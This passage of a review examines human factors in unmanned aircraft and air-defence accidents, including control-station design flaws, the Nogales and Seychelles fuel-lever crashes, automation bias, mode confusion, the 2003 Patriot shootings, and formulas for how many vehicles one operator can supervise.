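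*Impact of Remotely Piloted Aircraft Type on Operations* (Tvaryanas and Maupin, 2013) gives a lower figure for the same 88 human-error mishaps that Taranto analysed. Investigators had cited the technological environment, the heading that covers displays, warnings and controls, in 25 of 69 Predator cases and 6 of 19 Reaper cases. These make up 35% of the human-error mishaps and about 21% of all 149 mishaps in the period. The interface was therefore a recorded factor in a third to a half of human-error mishaps, depending on the analysis.

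These mishaps can also be used to test which errors are associated with a poor interface. When investigators cited the technological environment, the odds of their also citing an error of judgement were about three times as high. For misperception, such as misreading height, the odds were nearly eight times as high, though with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 31. In *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008) had earlier traced most of 48 crew-related Predator mishaps and incidents to organisational factors and the technological environment.

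The link with misperception is plausible, but it does not establish cause and effect. The same investigators assigned both codes to each accident, and an investigator who decides that a pilot misread a display is likely to look for a fault in the display. Tvaryanas and Maupin found no such link for skill-based errors, which include slips of the hand. These were the most common type of error, cited in 46 of the 88 accidents. Interfaces may contribute little to slips, or investigators may tend to stop looking for causes once they find that a pilot moved the wrong control.

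Tvaryanas and Maupin used a different statistical method from Taranto's but also concluded that the control station matters more than the type of aircraft. They warn, however, that 88 accidents may be too few to reveal a real difference between aircraft. Only 19 of the accidents involved the Reaper. The two aircraft also tended to have accidents in different phases of flight. Thirteen of the Reaper's 19 accidents happened during landing, compared with 24 of the Predator's 69, and more than half of the Predator's happened en route. Similar codes can therefore describe rather different events, so one has to look at individual accidents to see what part controls and displays played.

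### Commands the crew could not see

The crews of most of these aircraft issue commands through menus, knobs or a pre-planned route, and a computer carries them out. In many of the accidents Williams studied, the crew did not know what the aircraft had been commanded to do.

In one case, a Shadow was damaged when its automatic landing system failed. The crew sent a command to kill the engine, but the aircraft's antenna was broken and the command never got through. The control station's software kept waiting for an acknowledgement. The same crew then took control of a second Shadow that was coming in to land. As soon as the station connected to it, the aircraft received the pending command, shut down its engine and crashed. The crew had skipped items on the checklist for taking over an aircraft, but the station also did not clearly show that the engine-kill command was still pending. Williams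 coded the accident as both a procedural error and a display problem.

A Global Hawk, a large high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, was damaged while taxiing because its flight plan contained an error that someone should have caught much earlier. Global Hawk crews do not steer the aircraft; planners write the entire flight in advance, including the taxiing, and need three to five weeks to write and check a plan. On the accident flight, the aircraft developed a problem with the temperature of its electronics and landed at a pre-programmed alternate airport. The crew then commanded it to taxi. A fault in the planning software had entered a taxi speed of 155 knots, about 290 km/h, at that point in the plan. The aircraft accelerated, could not make a turn and ran off the runway, and its nose gear collapsed.

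The accident involved an interface vulnerability as well as a software fault, because the crew ordered the aircraft to taxi without seeing that the command included a speed of 155 knots. Few people would have confirmed that speed if the screen had shown it. The aircraft's status reports would have been little help, since they showed no trends and were in hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use.

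The loss of a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, in November 2000 is harder to classify. Ground handling had damaged its antennas, and its radar altimeter showed a height of two feet while the helicopter was hovering at 500. When it received the command to land, it descended two feet. The flight computer then registered a landing and shut down the engine, as designed. A second altitude reading on the crew's screen might have warned them not to give the command. Williams does not say whether they had one.

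In a Hunter accident, a member of the ground crew had switched off the autopilot. The pilot inside the control station, who normally flew with it on, had no display showing that it was off. Williams concluded that analysts could have foreseen many of these accidents by examining the interfaces and procedures beforehand. An analyst in the 1990s would have had a long list of possible failures and no easy way to tell which would happen, but checking whether the crew could see each command before it took effect would have revealed both the Shadow and the Global Hawk problems.

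### Four menus to switch off the autopilot

The Predator's control station looked more like a cockpit, with a stick, rudder pedals and a forward view, but its autopilot worked quite differently from what a pilot would expect. While the autopilot was on, moving the stick had no effect. To switch it off, the pilot had to go through four menus on a screen below the main view, which took about seven seconds on average. At its cruising speed of 70 knots, the Predator covers about 250 metres in that time.

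The main display did not show whether the autopilot was on. A pilot who saw the aircraft heading for trouble might therefore move the stick, get no response, and only then start going through the menus to turn the autopilot off. This could be urgent, because the autopilot sometimes commanded extreme manoeuvres that risked overstressing the aircraft. Contrary to Air Force standards, it also changed speed by raising or lowering the nose instead of adjusting engine power, so a pilot could misunderstand what it was doing.

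Tvaryanas's review, from which Williams took these details, lists further faults. Crews had to search through too many pages for information. Warnings did not attract attention, and some had no sound. Readings pilots needed to compare could be on separate pages. Critical commands had no special protection, and one pilot accidentally started a program that erased the aircraft's working memory in flight. Williams also cites Hoffman's example of a function-key sequence for the aircraft's lights that was nearly the same as the one for cutting off the engine. These examples do not show how many accidents each fault contributed to, and crews flew thousands of hours with all of them present. The autopilot menus are still among the clearest weaknesses on record, because someone measured the delay and because a crew needs to take over most quickly when something has already gone wrong.

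### One lever, two functions

The best-documented case is the Predator B that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006, while patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection. Its control station had two nearly identical consoles side by side. Normally the pilot used the left one and a camera operator the right one, but either could do either job, so that the crew could carry on if one failed. One of the levers on each console, called the condition lever, changed its function with the job. Carrigan and colleagues set out its positions:

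| Lever position | When the console controls the aircraft | When the console controls the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Narrows the iris |

A camera operator usually left the lever in the middle. The ordinary position on one console was therefore the position that stopped the engine on the other. Werfelman (2007), in *Reining in the UAs*, describes how this led to the crash:

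1. Soon after the pilot took over at 3 a.m., his console locked up. The system had no message for this fault, so a pilot had to infer it from readings that stopped changing.
2. The pilot told the camera operator that they needed to swap, and the camera operator left the control station. The checklist required someone at both consoles and the levers in matching positions. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use it.
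3. He switched control to the camera console. Its lever was in the middle, so the fuel valve closed and the engine stopped.
4. He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He deliberately cut the data link, expecting the aircraft to climb and follow its programmed route for a lost link. Without an engine it could only descend.
5. Now on battery power, the aircraft shut down equipment to save electricity, including its satellite link. Carrigan and colleagues point out that the automatic system for restarting the engine worked only with that link. The aircraft's radar transponder also lost power, and air traffic controllers could no longer see it.
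6. An instructor came in and noticed that the levers were in the wrong position. By then the aircraft was too low for the ground antenna to reach.

The aircraft hit the ground within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The pilot was experienced, with 3,571 flying hours, but only 27 of them were on the Predator B. Another 519 were on the earlier Predator, whose consoles had no condition levers to match when control passed between them. He had therefore spent those hours at a very similar station that did not require the step he forgot.

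### The wrong lever

The same lever caused another loss on 4 April 2012, this time without any change of console. An MQ-9 took off from the Seychelles with its flaps correctly extended. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* records that the operator, a contractor, did not raise them during the climb. At 9:26:24 he switched on an automatic speed control, and two seconds later a warning sounded. The sensor operator read out the on-screen message, "Flaps Override", at 9:26:30.

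The operator needed to move the flap lever to neutral to clear the warning. At 9:26:34 he pulled the condition lever back instead, which closed the fuel valve. Both levers were on the same panel. The screens showed that the engine had stopped, and the sensor operator pointed this out eight seconds later.

The aircraft was still close enough to glide back to the runway. On the way, the operator moved the landing-gear handle down but never pulled the trigger that was also needed to lower the gear. The message "Ready to Lower Landing Gear" stayed on his display until the end. The aircraft landed on its belly, bounced, skidded, rose again and came down in the sea four minutes and 15 seconds after take-off. The loss exceeded $8.9 million.

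In 2020 an MQ-9 crashed at Syracuse, New York, after its pilot mistook the fuel lever for the flap lever.

The interface contributed more to the first of the two errors in the Seychelles than to the second. The operator had just received a warning about the flaps when he reached for a lever and shut off the fuel. The panel allowed this one mistaken movement to stop a healthy engine at low altitude, because the lever's detent, a notch that resists movement, was not enough to prevent it. In the landing gear error, the message stayed in view, and a separate symbol on both consoles showed that the gear was still up. A technician who walked in during the last seconds noticed the message at once. Its wording could have been clearer, since a hurried pilot might take "ready" to mean that the gear was down, but the crew had also omitted the required camera check of the wheels.

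### Pilot error or design error?

The NTSB's *Brief of Aviation Accident Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007) gave the skipped checklist and the missing instructor as the probable cause of the crash. It listed the repeated console lockups, the manufacturer's poor maintenance and the border agency's weak oversight only as associated factors. It did not list the lever's double function as a cause or a factor.

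Carrigan and colleagues list the lever's design, the lockups and the restart system's dependence on the satellite link among the preconditions that made the pilot's error likely or worsened its consequences. They describe the error as mode confusion, in which a person acts as though a system were in one state when it is in another. Designers of crewed aircraft had known about mode confusion for years. Carrigan and colleagues think the station should have warned the pilot and blocked the transfer of control while the levers did not match.

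The two accounts agree on nearly all the facts, and their practical advice overlaps. The NTSB's first two recommendations to the border agency were to have the manufacturer modify the system to prevent inadvertent engine shutdowns, and to add clear visual and audible warnings of engine failure and console lockups. Carrigan and colleagues are right that the statement of probable cause focuses on the last human mistake, but they give the Board too little credit for the rest of its work. The difference matters most to people who later count accidents, because a database is more likely to contain the probable cause than the 22 recommendations.

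There is a serious case that the crew was to blame and that the station, though awkward, was safe for a competent crew. The procedure would have worked, and the pilot admitted skipping it. He had not completed 5 of his 32 required training events, and the border agency had approved him only on condition that an instructor was in the room. When the instructor arrived, he spotted the problem almost immediately.

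That argument is weak because crews had to rely on the procedure so often. A logbook recorded 16 lockups in the previous five months. If each one led to a change of console, and a well-trained pilot forgot to match the levers once in a hundred changes, an engine would stop about once every two and a half years. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, but even careful people make mistakes at some such rate, and the lockups made the changes more frequent and more hurried. Williams had also described a similar failure in December 2004, sixteen months before the crash. During a Coast Guard test of an Altair, an aircraft closely related to the Predator B, control passed to a second station where a fuel switch was in the wrong position, and the engine died. The aircraft was high enough for the crew to restart it.

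In the Seychelles case, the U.S. Air Force board blamed the operator for shutting off the fuel and the crew for not lowering the landing gear, and found that the operator's limited recent practice at launches had contributed substantially. The human factors it listed as causal or contributory were a procedural error, expectation, narrowed attention, poor cross-checking among the crew, and a lack of recent experience and proficiency. The board did not list control design, although the operator had apparently confused two levers. In the Djibouti case, coders had likewise left the display out of the factors they listed.

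Analysts tend to recommend remedies that match their professions. Nullmeyer and colleagues, two of whom worked for companies that provide military training, recommended more training. They had good reasons, since the number of students taking the Predator's teamwork course had risen from about 60 a year to 216, and at least half of new sensor operators were coming straight from basic training. Koch, a warrant officer at the Army's safety centre, asked commanders to supervise more closely and make spot checks. Carrigan and colleagues, who worked in an engineering laboratory, recommended changing the machine.

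The evidence on the condition lever favours the engineers. In three accidents over 14 years, pilots in Arizona, the Seychelles and New York unintentionally shut off the fuel. Investigators found personal shortcomings in at least the first two, but the pilots' backgrounds differed and the lever was common to all three. Retraining after each crash did not eliminate the mistake, though three cases in a large fleet cannot show how often it happens, since nobody has published a count of pilots who touched the wrong lever and noticed in time.

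Other accidents are less clear-cut. In one of Koch's examples, an aircraft flew into the ground because its crew had not loaded the terrain data into the control station. Koch treats this as a failure to follow the rules, and the crew had left out a basic step, but it was also possible to take off and fly a mission from that station without the data.

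## What happens to attention and judgement when the operator supervises instead of flying?

The crews at Nogales and in the Seychelles lost their aircraft by moving the wrong lever or leaving one in the wrong place. An operator who only supervises moves fewer levers, and so has fewer chances to make that kind of slip. But over long hours of watching, the operator may stop looking, believe the computer when it is wrong, lose track of which mode it is in, or take over too late.

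### Long watches

Vigilance is the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms and cockpits, Bainbridge (1983) concluded from early experiments that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes.

Drone crews watch for much longer than that. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes military missions as often monotonous and cites a 2005 simulator study in which operators' vigilance declined. It also describes a dispute about the cause. Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people, leave them little sense of control and may not resemble real control stations. Joel Warm and his colleagues blame automation itself, because it turns an active controller into a monitor however good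 the display is. If Hancock is right, a better control station could largely solve the problem, whereas Warm's explanation implies that designers can only soften it.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that came closer to real work than most vigilance tests. Participants supervised several simulated vehicles for four hours. An algorithm scheduled the vehicles, sometimes badly, and participants had to enter something only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. They were distracted almost half of the time. The best performer paid attention for most of the session. The runner-up, who scored only 1% lower, was distracted for almost a third of it, and four of the top five were distracted for more than a third.

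The runner-up kept switching back to the vehicles, just often enough to help the automation when necessary. Cummings and colleagues concluded that people can manage distraction by switching attention efficiently. This is evidence against the strict form of Bainbridge's rule, but it comes from a handful of high scorers, and the strategy suits tasks that can wait. A Predator at cruising speed covers more than two kilometres a minute, so an operator who looks back every five minutes might discover an engine failure ten kilometres after it began. The experiment also gives Warm some support, since a fairly realistic task did not hold people's attention, although Hancock could reply that volunteers in a simulator had nothing at stake.

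### Trusting what usually works

Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following its recommendation instead of checking other evidence. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and explained them as overlapping problems of attention. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it.

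Parasuraman had shown the effect of competing tasks in a 1993 experiment with Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh. Volunteers in a flight simulation steered by hand and managed fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. For some volunteers the system detected a constant share of the faults, and for others its reliability alternated between high and low. After about 20 minutes, those with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing the faults it missed. When monitoring the gauges was the only task, people noticed the faults well with either system.

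Complacency therefore looks more like rationing attention than laziness. An operator who has to steer, manage fuel and watch gauges is right to check the most reliable systems least often, and will occasionally miss a fault as a result. This makes it hard to assign blame after an accident. An investigator who knows which gauge failed will think the operator should have looked at it, but showing that the operator looked too seldom would require working out how often a sensible person would have looked, given everything else on the screens.

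An aid that gives wrong advice does more harm than one that gives none. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, gave people an aid that diagnosed faults in a process-control simulation. The aid was right for several trials, then without warning gave one group no advice and another group a wrong diagnosis. The group without advice became slower and somewhat less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy far more. People who get no advice at least know that they must find the fault themselves. The map in the invented valley flight failed in the more dangerous way, because its green arrow kept moving after the position reports had stopped.

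### Which mode is it in?

The same input can have different effects depending on an automated system's mode, as the Nogales pilot found with the condition lever. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tested how well experienced pilots keep track of modes, recording the eye movements of 20 Boeing 747-400 pilots during an hour-long simulated flight. The flight included events chosen to test the pilots' understanding of the automation.

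The pilots looked at basic readings, such as speed and height, far more than at the indicators of what the automation was doing. They often failed to notice when the automation changed mode by itself. At other times they looked at the new mode indication but didn't work out how the aircraft would behave.

An autopilot indicator on the Predator's main display would have been an obvious improvement, but an indicator alone is a weak remedy, because the airline pilots had indicators in front of them and still missed changes. It is probably even weaker for a remote pilot, who cannot hear the engines respond.

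### Taking over

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what is happening. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made the program fail. After the failure, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide on their own. How much awareness they lost depended on how much control over the decision they had kept while the program was working.

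In general, according to a lecture published by NASA, the more of a task automation does, the more it helps while it works and the worse people cope when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Extensive automation can still be worthwhile if failures are rare enough that years of better routine performance outweigh a single failure, unless that failure leads to the loss of an aircraft or a life.

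Bainbridge had argued in 1983 that the difficulty is built into the operator's job. Her argument has five premises:

1. Designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate.
2. Those tasks come down to monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.
3. People are bad at watching for rare faults. They also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if its owners installed it because it decides faster and better than they do.
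4. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of how the system behaves, and an up-to-date picture of its state. Skill and knowledge fade without use, and the picture takes time to build. Plant operators who worked by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process.
5. Operators usually have to take over when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled than average at that moment, and less busy.

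She concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone already in active control could do. The better the automation works, the less operators practise, so the most successful systems may need the most spending on training.

The premise about checking is too strong for many unmanned aircraft. An operator can see that an answer is absurd, as the Global Hawk's taxi speed was, without repeating the computer's calculations. Bainbridge herself thought a person could still judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable. This check fails when the wrong answer looks ordinary, as an altitude wrong by a few hundred feet often does.

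Loss of manual skill matters less for an aircraft that nobody steers by hand, because its operator takes over by choosing another route or altitude, which depends more on knowledge. But practice still matters where crews have to work quickly with controls they seldom use, as in the Seychelles. Bainbridge also worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned as manual operators, which their successors would never acquire. Drone operators who have never flown any other aircraft are in the same position as those successors.

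Experimental results on her conclusion are mixed. In the simulated accident that Cummings described, supervisors did no worse than people controlling manually. A study by Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young, which Bainbridge cited, found that people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the more complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Automation can free a pilot to think about the emergency.

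Bainbridge thought a person could take over from automation if the process allowed several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought the system should not be built. An unmanned aircraft can face both situations in one flight. The Altair crew had time to restart their engine, while a pilot who loses the engine just after take-off may have only seconds. Her argument is therefore a good guide to which phases of flight need automatic protection, but it does not show that people cannot supervise at all.

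Bainbridge's first remedy was to add alarms, "even alarms on alarms". But she saw that if people miss rare faults, they will also miss the rare occasion when an alarm stops working, and that too many flashing lights confuse them.

### Aids that are sometimes wrong

Alarms and target detectors make mistakes. Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated in 2007 that an aid that is less than about 70% reliable can be worse than none, because operators spend time checking it and abandon correct answers when it disagrees, instead of ignoring it. The 70% is a rough figure from many experiments and should not serve as a pass mark for any particular device.

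A single figure also does not show what kind of mistakes the aid makes. Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, studied a system that looked for military targets alongside the operator of a simulated drone. Such a system raises an alert when the evidence for a target reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. The table shows an invented example in which a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, ten of which are tanks.

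| Setting | Tanks flagged | False alarms | Objects classified correctly | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 9 | 99 | 90% | 8% |
| High threshold | 6 | 10 | 98.6% | 38% |
| Never sounds | 0 | 0 | 99% | none |

Almost nothing in the camera's view is a tank, so a detector that never sounds an alarm has the best overall accuracy. When targets are this rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector will be false.

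If misses stop operators from trusting the aid when it is quiet, they have to keep searching the video themselves and neglect their other tasks. After enough false alarms, they respond to alerts late or not at all, even when an alert is real.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* favours tolerating false alarms. In its experiment, aids prone to misses hurt performance, while a setting that produced four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task. This ratio makes sense where the operator can dismiss a false alarm with a glance, but it would be a poor choice for an alert that leads straight to a missile launch.

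### Operators who trust too little

Researchers call relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting useful automation "disuse". Much of the early evidence was of disuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. In an experiment Ephrath reported in 1980, a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well. The soldiers at Fort Carson may be a later example, unless their vehicles' faults justified their distrust.

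*Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* measured how efficiently people use advice from an accurate automated aid. On each trial, participants decided which of two kinds of signal they were seeing, and the aid gave its own answer and how certain it was. The aid's sensitivity was 3 on the standard scale, d′, which means it is right about 93% of the time if the two kinds of signal are equally common and it favours neither. The experimenters compared the results with mathematical models of how two judges might pool their evidence, from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. People working with the aid did little better than the least efficient models predicted, and combined evidence much less efficiently than pairs of people do. Telling operators how certain the machine is may therefore not be enough to make them use it well.

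A heavier workload can make people rely on automation either more or less. In Parasuraman's experiment, having more to do led people to check the automation less. But H. Wallace Sinaiko, whom Bainbridge quotes, found that operators left most of the work to a computer when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. This may be because Parasuraman's volunteers were busy with something else, while Sinaiko's operators shared one task with the computer and took it back when it became demanding.

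Experience with AI seems to matter as well. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. Participants had to identify aircraft in a national security scenario, with advice that supposedly came from a human or an AI. Horowitz and Kahn varied how thoroughly the adviser had been tested and trained, and examined when participants changed their answers to follow the advice.

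People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. People's choices also depended on how difficult the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how competent the adviser was said to be.

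The study undermines any general claim that people over-trust or under-trust machines. It also suggests that brief training might take recruits from wariness to overconfidence and leave them there. However, the survey compared different people at one time rather than following anyone through a course, so those who knew more about AI may have differed in other ways. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. This is plausible for a single judgement by someone new to the job, but a survey cannot reproduce months of seeing the same system get it right.

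### Patriot in 2003

The best-documented combat case comes from Patriot, an air-defence system rather than an unmanned vehicle. Its radar and computer classify approaching objects, and a crew in a cabin supervises missile launches against them. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the crew on the loop.

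*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, learned this from an engineer. Patriot worked lower down, where there were many more aircraft to confuse with missiles. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

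On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading for the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

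The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists eight groups of contributory factors, and trust in automation is only part of one of them. The computer's description of an anti-radiation missile covered types worldwide, so it was broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left its crew without a wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second kind of query. The Tornado's answering equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit did not warn of every such failure. The Tornado's crew therefore also faced an interface weakness, because they had checked the switches but had no way to know that the equipment was not replying.

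To get a second look before any launch, commanders then left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

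In an earlier summary, US Central Command said the battery mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In both versions, people acted on a missile track when there was no missile. In Hawley's version, the shooting is also a clear case of mode confusion, because an order to get ready became an order to fire. The precaution that commanders added after the first shooting contributed to the second.

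Patriot rarely made such mistakes, but it had many chances to make them. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But US batteries carried out only 11 engagements, so 18% of them were against friendly aircraft. As with the tank detector in the table, a system that seldom misclassifies aircraft can still be wrong in a large share of its alerts. The one-in-20,000 figure counts only shootings and excludes cases where a crew saw a false track and held fire.

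Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Boredom does not explain these shootings well, since in both cases people noticed the track and acted on it quickly. Automation bias explains the Tornado case better, but even there the crew checked a second source, which matched the computer's result. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but waiting might have killed them if the track had been a real anti-radiation missile.

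*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army handled human factors in the system's development, attributes most of the responsibility to how the Army had prepared its crews. Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. The Army taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Hawley had warned of such problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he had a stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training that taught crews to trust the system. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who gave the order on 2 April because he had not aborted the missile in flight, a judgement Hawley considers hindsight.

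The Defense Science Board called for more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army added oversight of launch decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events did not go as scripted, and that crews did not stay in the job long enough to become experts. He doubts that requiring human control achieves much if a barely trained operator can satisfy the requirement.

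Friendly-fire losses have also continued elsewhere in air defence. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. According to *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025), a Navy investigation blamed rushed training, failed equipment and miscommunication.

Giving operators more control also carries risks. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 a substantial success, with all nine missiles engaged and none causing damage or deaths among coalition forces. It also accepted that heavy missile attacks would need largely automatic operation. Hawley agrees, and warns that crews who distrust the system and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. A crew trained to doubt every track would have suited Iraq, where friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, but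 might fail against dozens of missiles arriving at once.

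## How many vehicles can one person supervise?

Each unmanned aircraft has usually needed several people to operate it, and armed forces would like one person to supervise several aircraft instead. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) write in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* that fewer operators would cost less to pay and train. But each extra vehicle takes up some of the operator's attention. How many vehicles one person can manage depends on how long each can go without attention and how much it then needs.

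### Neglect time and interaction time

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a given direction until it meets a tree or rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is roughly the time it takes to reach the next obstacle. Interaction time is how long the operator must spend on the robot to get it working acceptably again. Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can operate effectively at once.

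Suppose a drone flies acceptably for 120 seconds on its own and then needs 30 seconds of attention:

1. The operator spends 30 seconds on one drone and leaves it.
2. That drone can now fly unattended for 120 seconds, which gives the operator time to visit four others for 30 seconds each.
3. The operator returns to the original drone just as it needs help again.

The operator can therefore manage five drones. In general:

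fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The added 1 is the drone the operator is attending to. Olsen and Goodrich write the formula as the sum of the two times divided by interaction time, which also gives 150 ÷ 30 = 5. They prefer the term "interaction effort" because most of the work is mental and nobody can time it exactly.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that this formula describes a perfect operator. In practice a vehicle that needs help often has to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator has not noticed the problem. They added this waiting time to the denominator:

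fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds, the operator can supervise 120 ÷ 60 + 1 = 3 drones, two fewer than with no waiting.

The change makes most sense when the operator has not noticed a problem. An operator who watches the screens for 30 seconds before seeing that a drone is in trouble, then spends 30 seconds helping it, has used a full minute. When drones queue, however, the operator is usefully busy with another one. Adding that delay to the denominator penalises the drone's poor performance but does not measure the operator's time, so the revised formula probably underestimates how many drones one person can supervise where queues cause most of the waiting.

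In Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment, twelve people, most with military and flying experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in a queue. Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by between 36% and 67%, depending on which planning aid people used. The drop was smallest with an aid that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

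Another aid warned of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. People who used it kept trying to perfect the schedule and overlooked aircraft that needed attention. Only three people used each aid, so the ranking of the aids is uncertain. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles a person will manage.

### What the formula leaves out

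The formula uses averages and works only if the vehicles need help at different times. In the example, an operator with five drones is busy every second. If a storm or a broken link affects all five at once, the last drone waits 120 seconds for help. An adversary could also deliberately make all five need help at once.

Operators need some spare time even when there are no emergencies. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, three drones keep the operator busy for 90 of every 150 seconds, or 60% of the time, and four do so for 80%. A planner who kept to the 70% limit would therefore assign no more than three drones, even if none ever had to wait.

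The formula treats all vehicles as identical, so mixed fleets need a different calculation. One option is to add up each vehicle's "robot attention demand", Olsen and Goodrich's term for the share of an operator's time that one robot takes up. Each drone in the example takes 20%. A ground robot that needs 30 seconds of help in every minute would take 50%, so two drones and one such robot would take 90%. This sum leaves out the effort of remembering what each kind of machine can do. Operators may also divide their attention badly. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, describes an experiment in which people with both aircraft and ground robots tended to ignore a ground robot that was just as effective.

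Switching between vehicles also takes time. Olsen and Goodrich divide each visit into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the command. They think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are. This step also becomes harder as the fleet grows, so interaction time rises with the number of vehicles, whereas the formula holds it constant. If understanding a drone's situation again added 15 seconds to each visit in the example, the operator could manage three drones instead of five.

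Nobody has a good general figure for how much time a person loses when switching between vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell's software recorded which aircraft a person had selected, but it could not detect when the person had understood that aircraft's situation. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching tasks slowed responses by several seconds. In another experiment, people watched video from an aircraft and a ground vehicle, and seldom noticed when a target's icon moved on their map. They were especially likely to miss the movement when the ground vehicle had just stopped and its status bar was flashing.

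Fan-out also depends on what counts as acceptable performance. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by making the robot slower, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. The operator could manage more robots, but each would get less done.

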